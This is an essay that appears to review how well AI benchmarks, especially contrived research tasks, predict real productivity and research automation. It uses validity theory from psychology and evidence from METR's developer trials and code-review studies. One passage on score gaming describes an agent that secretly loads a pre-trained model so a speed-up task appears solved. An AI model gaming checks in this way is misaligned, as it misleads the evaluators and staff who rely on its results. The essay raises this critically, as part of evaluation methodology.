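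There is also evidence that models good at one skill tend to be good at others. Researchers have studied this with factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying quantities could explain the correlations among many scores. In people, a general factor of intelligence typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent in models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between two tests in the 2023 paper's data was 0.73, compared with 0.56 in another study of 29 models.

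Later results are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten common benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor, among 19 models on five benchmarks. All its correlations were positive, but the one between HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04. Some of these correlations may rest on as few as five models, so the 0.04 could be due to chance.

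On this evidence, a model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on most others, which supports using a few tests to judge untested skills. But a general factor among benchmarks may not extend to abilities that none of them measures, such as choosing a research direction. The factor may also look stronger than it is because such studies combine models of very different sizes and ages. For example, if developers improved both programming and general knowledge every year, the two skills would be highly correlated across old and new models even if they were otherwise unrelated.

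### Six successive models

The same problem affects any validity coefficient calculated from successive models. Suppose a laboratory has used six models in succession and measured its staff's productivity with each, as a multiple of their productivity without AI. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Test score | Productivity | Change in score | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
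| 1 | 20 | 1.05 | | |
| 2 | 35 | 1.10 | +15 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.20 | +15 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.30 | +10 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 75 | 1.50 | +15 | +0.20 |
| 6 | 85 | 2.00 | +10 | +0.50 |

The correlation between score and productivity is about 0.90, far higher than for any method of selecting people. But productivity has a correlation of 0.92 with the model number in the left-hand column, so the order in which the models came out predicts productivity slightly better than the test scores do. Anything else that rose steadily over the period would predict it about as well.

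One way to remove a shared trend is to correlate the changes from each model to the next. That correlation is about −0.55, because the largest gain in productivity came with one of the smallest gains in score. This isn't good evidence against the test either, since there are only five changes and leaving out the last one changes the correlation to +0.13.

Studies of applicants rarely have this problem, because they compare people who do the same job in the same period. A laboratory that records how much correction each model's work needs could likewise compare only models released in the same season, preferably by different companies. A high correlation among those models would be much more convincing than a correlation of 0.90 across six generations.

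A shared trend is a reasonable basis for a short-term forecast, as long as nothing important changes. If scores and productivity have risen together for six models, they will probably rise together for a seventh. The forecast is likely to fail if developers start to train directly for the test, or if a bottleneck elsewhere in the laboratory stops productivity from rising, and the correlation of 0.90 can't be used to predict either change.

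### What a research task adds to a general index

Because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, an evaluator should ask whether a research benchmark predicts anything that a general measure of AI capability doesn't. The best-known general measure is Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes it as a combination of 37 benchmarks. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

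expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and a model one unit above it scores 73 per cent. Epoch AI chooses the values of a, C and D that best fit all the published scores, which lets it place models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

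Psychologists call the extra predictive power of a second test its incremental validity. Let r₁ be the correlation of the general index with productivity, r₂ that of the research task with productivity, and r₁₂ the correlation between the index and the task. The share of the variation in productivity that the two account for together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

and the increment is R² − r₁². Suppose that r₁ is 0.80 and r₂ is 0.75. The index alone then accounts for 64 per cent of the variation. What the research task adds depends almost entirely on how closely it follows the index:

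| Correlation between index and task | Index and task together | Added by the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75% | 11 points |
| 0.80 | 67% | 3 points |
| 0.90 | 64.5% | 0.5 points |

A research task can therefore predict well by itself and still add almost nothing to what the index already predicts. Work samples seemed to add more for human applicants. Schmidt and Hunter calculated in 1998 that adding a work sample to a test of general ability raises the validity from 0.51 to 0.63, though both figures depend on the older estimates.

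Nobody has published the productivity data needed for the same calculation on AI models, but there is some indirect evidence on both sides. Todd found that Anthropic's version of the index and METR's time horizon correlate closely enough to estimate one from the other. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, the index implied a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite. If such estimates are usually accurate, the time horizon adds little information beyond the index. But research tasks can rank models differently from a general average, as they did in GDPx.

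The answer also depends on which tasks the index already includes, because a research benchmark will add less if many of them are similar to it. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's.

A general measure may also stay useful for longer, as the Navy's written tests did with Siegel and Bergman's recruits. Cascio and Aguinis cite further evidence that general tests stay useful longer than narrow ones. One reason is that people's relative performance changes. In a study of sewing machine operators, first-month performance correlated more closely with performance in the second month than in the fifth, although the work was routine. Work in AI laboratories is changing much faster than sewing, so a benchmark modelled on this year's engineering tasks could lose its value quickly. A general index can last longer because its designers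 keep adding new benchmarks, although each addition slightly changes what it measures.

### Order and distance

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI benchmarks can usually show which of two models is more capable but not by how much. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal gains in benchmark scores represent equal gains in capability. In the example of the six models, the 10 points between the last two may represent a bigger advance than the 15 points between the first two, which is another reason to be wary of the correlation of −0.55.

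The capabilities index looks more like a thermometer, with equal steps, but Lewis points out that the formula determines the size of those steps. Its S-shaped curve makes the distance from 50 to 73 per cent equal to the distance from 73 to 88 per cent. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances, although the order of the models would hardly change. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem and worries more about the choice of benchmarks. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers began releasing models trained to reason. If the new tests separate those models more sharply than older tests would, progress would seem to speed up even if its true rate were constant. METR's suite has a similar join between its short and long tasks, so the two measures may not be independent evidence of the acceleration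 they both show in 2024.

Time horizons have natural units, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the horizon would be a better measure of capability, and exponential growth in horizons would mean roughly steady progress.

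A forecaster can answer that predicting productivity doesn't require a true scale of capability. The forecaster can fit a curve to the scores and productivity of many models, and the curve will account for any unevenness in the scale. In the invented data, a score of 75 goes with a productivity of 1.5 and a score of 85 with 2. If higher scores always go with higher productivity, a model that scores 80 will have a productivity between 1.5 and 2, whatever the points measure.

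This is a good answer for models within the range of the data, but forecasts of research automation are about models beyond it. For a score of 95, the same data show only that productivity is at least 2, and the upper limit depends on how the forecaster extends the curve. Claims about the speed of progress have the same weakness. According to Todd, Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in about two on Anthropic's index. No earlier Anthropic model had scored as high, so the six-month figure depended on extending the old trend as a straight line, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Mythos Preview was roughly on trend when outside analysts converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, which let them compare the model with those of other companies.

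## Construct validity and the argument from score to claim

Until AI companies publish data on how much their laboratories gain from agents, outsiders can't correlate benchmark scores with those gains, so evaluators have to argue from what the tasks seem to measure. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, because there is no single outcome to check scores against. They call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. For most contrived research tasks, the construct is the ability to do AI research.

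### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other things, some of them observable. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

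The network for a research benchmark might include the expectations that experienced researchers beat students, that scores follow other research tasks more closely than they follow trivia quizzes, and that laboratory staff spend less time correcting high-scoring models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the comparison between related and unrelated tests to 56 AI benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl admit that if two tests fail to correlate as expected, researchers can't tell which test is at fault, or whether the theory is. The method also takes a lot of work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed their advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

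Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of a score's meaning and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. RE-Bench scores could be valid as a measure of engineering skill but invalid as a measure of readiness to run a laboratory. Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence about validity. If agents score badly only because of a ban on pretrained models, and a government delays a safety rule because of those scores, the resulting harm counts against that use of the test. Harm that follows from an accurate score is a policy issue rather than evidence of invalidity.

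Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, give a simpler definition: a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations aren't enough, since two things can rise together without either causing the other. If "research ability" isn't a single attribute of language models, then under this definition no test can measure it.

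Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validity as the strength of an argument. Evaluators first state what they want to conclude from a score, then list the inferences needed to reach that conclusion and check each one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts this approach for machine learning. Timo Freiesleben objects that it can't explain what a word like "reasoning" means, which requires a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl describe. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replies that many practical claims don't need such words. Without defining research ability, a laboratory can find out whether agents with high scores write better code. That makes Kane's approach the most useful for everyday decisions, but forecasts beyond the conditions already observed still raise the question of causes.

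### Messick's two threats

Messick describes two ways a score can misrepresent a construct, which parallel deficiency and contamination in a criterion. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test omits part of the ability. For example, *FML-bench* gives the agent an established method to improve, so its scores don't measure whether the agent can tell which methods are worth improving.

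Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can lower scores, as when a history test is so wordy that poor readers fail it. Similarly, an agent may lose points on RE-Bench because it misjudges how much of its eight hours is left, a weakness that hardly matters in a laboratory without that limit. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading test in which some musicians already know the piece.

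An agent that has memorised a solution is in the same position as those musicians. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that such contamination is likely even if developers act in good faith. The same problem can arise without any leak, because researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark develop methods that suit that benchmark in particular. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by other researchers.

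*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) looks for contamination by comparing models released before and after each benchmark was published. If the later models do better on that benchmark than their other scores predict, their training data may have included the questions. The study found that benchmarks worked differently for the two groups.

Score gaming means earning points without doing the task. An agent asked to shorten the running time of a training script could save a finished model in advance and have the script load it, so that the script finishes in seconds without training anything. The score then reflects how readily the agent exploits the scoring program, which may differ a good deal between models.

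Memorisation and gaming both inflate scores, but they affect a laboratory differently. Messick notes that reading skill is a legitimate part of a score used only to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Similarly, a model that remembers standard solutions is useful to a team that needs them, although its score is poor evidence that it can find new ones. A model that games its tests may also game its work, in which case staff have to check everything it does. Undetected gaming could therefore put the least trustworthy model at the top of the ranking.

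### From one run to a decision

Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on RE-Bench's GPU kernel-writing task, close to the reference solution's score. In Kane's approach, four inferences lead from that result to a laboratory's decision to give its kernel work to agents.

| Inference | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The kernel is correct and nearly as fast as the reference | Checks on new inputs, repeated timings, inspection of the run |
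| Generalisation | The agent would do as well on similar kernels under test conditions | Many kernels chosen by a stated rule, repeated runs, hidden tasks |
| Extrapolation | The agent would write useful kernels in the laboratory | Records of which kernels engineers kept and how long they spent on instructions and corrections |
| Decision | The laboratory should hand over the work | The cost of errors and a comparison with the alternatives |

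Scoring a kernel is fairly easy because a computer can check the output and time the run. Scoring is harder when a language model does the grading, as in PaperBench. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial benchmark on which agreement was only 0.61 for a model's grades, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

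Generalisation covers only tasks that the test could reasonably have included. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam provider Cambridge Assessment, separates these from the wider range of situations in which people want to use the ability. Rerunning a kernel task shows how much luck affected the result, but not how the agent would do on another kernel. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three checks, from mild to severe. Evaluators can hold back some tasks, rank agents on some types of task and test them on another, or reword the tasks and add irrelevant details. The paper also cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which correlations between rankings were between 0.32 and 0.85.

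Extrapolation is the weakest of the four inferences for research automation. The evidence it needs is in the companies' own records, and the conditions change most at this point, because the agent moves from a fixed problem with an instant score to vague requests in a large shared codebase. Reynolds explains why adding more test tasks of the same kind doesn't help. High scores on RE-Bench are equally consistent with "can do AI research" and "can improve a given number within eight hours", because the two descriptions differ only in cases that RE-Bench doesn't contain.

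*The Price of Intelligence* reached a different verdict when it checked Kane's four inferences for a price index of AI services. Scoring failed because of differences between older and newer models, and generalisation was not established. Extrapolation passed, and so did the decision inference, although the estimates were most precise for the best models, the opposite of the study's prediction. A pass for a price index doesn't carry over to laboratory research, where the outcome is different. The study also warns that agreement between benchmarks on rankings doesn't justify claims about levels.

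Good prediction alone doesn't justify a decision either. *Evaluating Test Validity* (Shepard, 1993) makes this point about school readiness tests. Such a test may correctly predict which children will struggle, but a school that keeps them at home for another year also needs evidence that waiting helps. Likewise, a laboratory needs to know whether its engineers would do something more valuable with the time they save on kernels.

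Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument can't make up for weakness in another. If each of the four inferences independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). If extrapolation had only a 30 per cent chance, the whole argument's chance could not exceed 30 per cent, even with perfect scoring and generalisation.

Reynolds adds that studies that are each sound may not support a single argument when combined. An evaluator might test a model with one set of tools, while a laboratory measures the quality of code that the same model wrote with other tools and that engineers then corrected. Both results can be true even if the benchmark result has no bearing on the laboratory's. Reynolds gives a real example from law, in which companies advertised research tools as free of invented content because of how they had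 built them, but a later evaluation found invented content in more than 17 per cent of answers.

### The competition behind a correlation of −0.13

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* opens with an apparent failure of generalisation in a competition with 149 teams. Public and hidden rankings in one track had a correlation of −0.13, so a team's public rank seemed not to predict its hidden rank. The figure comes from Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, and is based on 13 teams.

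The agents had to answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a chiller a temperature sensor can detect. Every team used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. In the planning track, teams could change the prompts that divided a question into steps. In the execution track, they could change the code that carried out a fixed plan. Teams submitted agents for seven and a half weeks, and the organisers ran them on 11 questions. Teams saw their scores and some feedback but never the questions. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 other questions. Most registered teams did not reach this stage, and only 11 received a final rank across both tracks.

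| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation of public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The data are too limited to support the conclusion of Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that public execution scores give no information about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only", though it also counts the result as partial support for its own position.

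Chance could easily produce such a figure. With 11 questions, each is worth about nine points. If an agent can answer 55 per cent of all possible questions, and the organisers pick 11 at random, its score has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 11), or 15 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 21 points, so the public leader's fall of 28 points in the execution track, from 73 to 45, is not very surprising. Range restriction adds to the problem, because all the teams used the same model and many had the same score.

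The hidden questions were also less novel than the description suggests. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues say the questions came from unseen classes of equipment, but most of those they list are variations on the public ones, such as a request for data on Chiller 3 instead of Chiller 6.

The planning track has better evidence. Its ranking held up moderately well while the average score fell by 11 points, so the public scores predicted how teams would rank better than how high they would score. Part of the fall is expected from choosing each team's best public result, since the best of many attempts is usually a lucky one. *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another competition, where 65 per cent of the 66 teams scored lower on the hidden questions and teams with higher public scores tended to fall further.

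Both competitions compared test questions with other test questions. They are evidence about generalisation, and they leave extrapolation to real work untouched.

### What 445 benchmarks report about their validity

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully designers argue for their benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that were clearly off the subject. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and recorded how each paper defined the ability being tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

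Of the 445 papers, 78 per cent defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 53 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

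Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies each of them to contrived research tasks.

| Recommendation | Application to a research task |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State whether "research" includes choosing the problem |
| Measure only that ability | Let agents retry if they fail only on the output format |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample from an inventory of laboratory work |
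| Admit the limits of reused material | Report which tasks come from public papers or competitions |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some tasks secret |
| Compare models statistically | Publish margins of error with every score |
| Analyse errors | Check whether failed runs show poor ideas or misread rules |
| Justify the validity of the benchmark | Explain why coping with a ban on division should matter for research |

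When two experts read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52 after allowing for chance), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. The review's counts are also based on what the papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The counts therefore don't support the stronger statement, in Bean and colleagues' summary for a University of Oxford website, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

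### A nonsensical task that predicts

Suppose an agent's task is to rearrange invented symbols according to arbitrary rules, which has nothing to do with research. Suppose also that, across 20 recent models, scores on this task correlate 0.91 with the gains that laboratories report. As *Prediction and Validity* explains, a measure can be useful for prediction without being a valid measure of any construct. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks but will use a block test that predicts something about their work.

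A laboratory choosing between two models released in the same month can rely on the correlation without knowing why the symbols work, as long as the correlation also holds among models of the same age.

But the correlation between the score and the laboratory's gain must have some cause, and it will last only as long as that cause does. Suppose that a general ability with a variance of 1 raises both, and that each also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The correlation is then 1 / √(1.1 × 1.1), or 0.91. Now suppose developers learn that customers look at the symbol task and start training for it, some much more than others. If this adds a variance of 1 to the scores, unrelated to general ability, the correlation falls to 1 / √(2.1 × 1.1), or 0.66, even though no model's research ability has changed. If all developers trained for the task equally, the correlation would stay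 at 0.91, but forecasts of gains based on the scores would be too high.

The correlation could also break if the laboratories change. If the gains so far came from faster coding, and the next ones depend on choosing better experiments, scores on the symbol task may no longer track gains. Cronbach and Meehl argue that testers need constructs because practitioners often have to make predictions about situations where nobody has tried the test, such as a fully automated laboratory. A forecaster has no grounds for extending the curve to such a laboratory just because the symbol task has worked so far. Knowing which abilities a task draws on would at least let the forecaster ask whether the new work needs them.

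Existing contrived tasks are less arbitrary than this, since even the RE-Bench task that forbids division requires the agent to train a model and notice when training goes wrong. Developers could test how much of the score comes from such skills by training one of two identical copies of a model on a research benchmark and giving both to their staff without saying which is which. If the trained copy scored higher but was no more useful to the staff, its extra points would not reflect research ability.

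## Where benchmark success did and did not carry over to real work

Most of the evidence on whether benchmark scores carry over to useful work comes from open-source software, because its code, bug reports and review discussions are public. This evidence is therefore more about coding than research. The main exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

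In early 2025 the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, without human help. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial for METR to test whether the same models would speed up programmers, as seemed likely from their benchmark scores.

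Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to ignore the AI when they expected it not to help.

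| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the slowdown could have been very small. The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

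The developers fixed their list of tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. With AI they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which would have looked like a gain if the study had measured productivity by counting lines.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

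- the developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help
- they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add
- the projects were large and old, with 1.1 million lines of code on average
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked

The trial was too small to test these explanations separately, but designers remove familiarity, size and unwritten knowledge when they make a task self-contained. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers had to write a very basic web server, and those with AI were 56 per cent faster. Staff at an AI laboratory work in large codebases that they know well, so in this respect their work is more like the tasks in the trial than the web server task.

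The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models are many generations old. But it shows that a model can solve about half of a realistic benchmark and still slow skilled people down.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results in February 2026. The data cover more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (confidence interval −38 to +9) and the new recruits 4 per cent less (−15 to +9). Neither estimate shows the slowdown found in the first trial, but both intervals include zero.

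METR thinks these figures are a poor guide to the real effect and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

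Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time by 5 per cent on eight of them and by 80 per cent on the other two. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20 per cent. If the developer leaves out the two tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6 per cent speedup overall, but 12 per cent on tasks for which developers had predicted a large gain. Gains could have been larger still on tasks that developers never submitted, but nobody measured those.

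The data have other faults. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the study suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration". The original update more cautiously describes the data as only very weak evidence for the size of any increase, which fits the numbers better. Developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but the trial can't establish by how much. This kind of trial also gets harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

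### Passing the tests and passing review

One possible reason for the slowdown in the first trial is that automatic tests check only part of what a project needs. To examine this, METR (2025) had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects alone. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored each attempt with tests that the agent couldn't see, written by the person who had originally done the task. The agent passed 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

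METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't do its main job properly.

The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. So an agent's unusable code could still save work if the estimate is right and reading the code doesn't take too long. But the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and nobody made the repairs.

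The 38 per cent success rate is close to what we would expect from METR's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so it should succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of 1.3 hours. In Kane's terms, generalisation from METR's suite to automatically scored tasks in real projects held up quite well, at least in this small sample, but extrapolation from passing tests to producing code that the project could use failed.

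METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues. The solutions came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

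Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent has an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. The result is less severe than in the 2025 study, in which nothing was ready to merge, but the newer study's tasks were much easier. Human solutions to them changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

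Models with similar test scores could also differ in code quality. In the study, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same number of solutions that passed the tests (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code was substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

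Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work.

### One attempt without feedback

Neither of METR's studies shows that the agents could not produce acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work once and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after review, and the 47 human solutions in the merge study had already been through that process. A short instruction might also fix many of the faults, such as missing documentation. METR used a basic agent in the 2025 study and spent only a few hours on its instructions.

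Maintainers need to know how much human time it takes to get an agent's work accepted. Suppose a task takes a person 78 minutes, and each round of comments on an agent's attempt takes ten. If the maintainer accepts the work after three rounds, the agent has saved 48 minutes. If it takes eight rounds, the comments take longer than doing the task alone. METR can't distinguish between these cases with its data, but it suggests a future study comparing the total time people and agents need to finish a solution.

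Both studies are therefore good evidence that a benchmark score should not be read as the share of real problems an agent can resolve unaided. They are weak evidence about how well agents do when a team reviews their work and sends it back for revision, which is how most teams would use them. The newest model in either study dates from September 2025.

### Messier tasks

Real work has other complications that benchmarks leave out. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of METR's time-horizon paper, lists 16 of these "messiness" factors, including irreversible mistakes that are easy to make, limited resources, an environment that changes while the agent works, and unclear criteria for success. METR's raters gave each task in HCAST and RE-Bench one point for every factor that applied.

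The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The task of writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

Messiness therefore lowered success rates, but it didn't seem to slow their growth. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. At that pace, the 8-percentage-point drop from one extra point of messiness equals very roughly half a year of progress.

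The linear relationship between messiness and success rate can't be extended to research papers. A paper that scores 12 is nearly nine points messier than the average task, which would lower the success rate by about 70 percentage points. For most models of the time, that would put it below zero, so the relationship must stop being linear at some point. No task in the suite was messy enough to show where, or whether models are improving equally fast on such work.

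The raters also chose factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the day, which probably exaggerates the effect. And a complication that slows people down can help an agent. In one HCAST task, the agent must find a fact in a folder of documents. METR made the task messier by replacing the file names with meaningless ones and removing the name of the report from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original question mentioned the "AR report", while the document used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

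### Is the time-horizon graph worth anything?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too contrived for anyone to draw conclusions from its chart of rising time horizons. No model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real engineering.

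Witkin also criticises the human times behind the chart. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people in its professional network. It paid by the hour, which gave many of them a reason to work slowly. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on a few issues from its code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long. If the chart used times from people who know the code, a model with a five-hour horizon might have a horizon of one hour or less.

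In METR's January 2026 clarification, Thomas Kwa accepts that the tasks are tidier than real work and that the best engineers at AI companies would finish them faster. METR also mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance work on which a task's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours a task takes, so this is evidence against human time as a general measure of difficulty. Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

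Kwa still stands by the long-run rate of growth. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so in Kwa's view even errors that depend on a task's length wouldn't change the doubling time much. Witkin thinks such errors could matter a great deal. Experts may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true growth slower than the chart suggests.

A rough calculation suggests that such errors would matter less than Witkin implies. METR's task lengths span a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR has the shortest tasks right but overstates the longest tenfold, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range is a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings. Models would then have covered ten doublings in the same number of years, so the doubling time would be about nine months instead of seven. Forecast milestones would come later, but horizons would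 still be growing exponentially.

The 30 per cent figure is also out of date. By early 2026, METR described even an enlarged version of the suite as nearly saturated, which could hardly be true if models still failed most of the messier tasks.

The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a fairly good guide to how often it would pass the tests on 18 real tasks that weren't in METR's suite. Witkin therefore goes too far in saying that the graph should not change anyone's views at all, a claim made in a reply to a reader on Transformer, the publication that carried the article. Witkin's criticism is much stronger against anyone who treats a horizon as an amount of an experienced employee's work, and METR agrees on that point.

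### From a speedrun to large models

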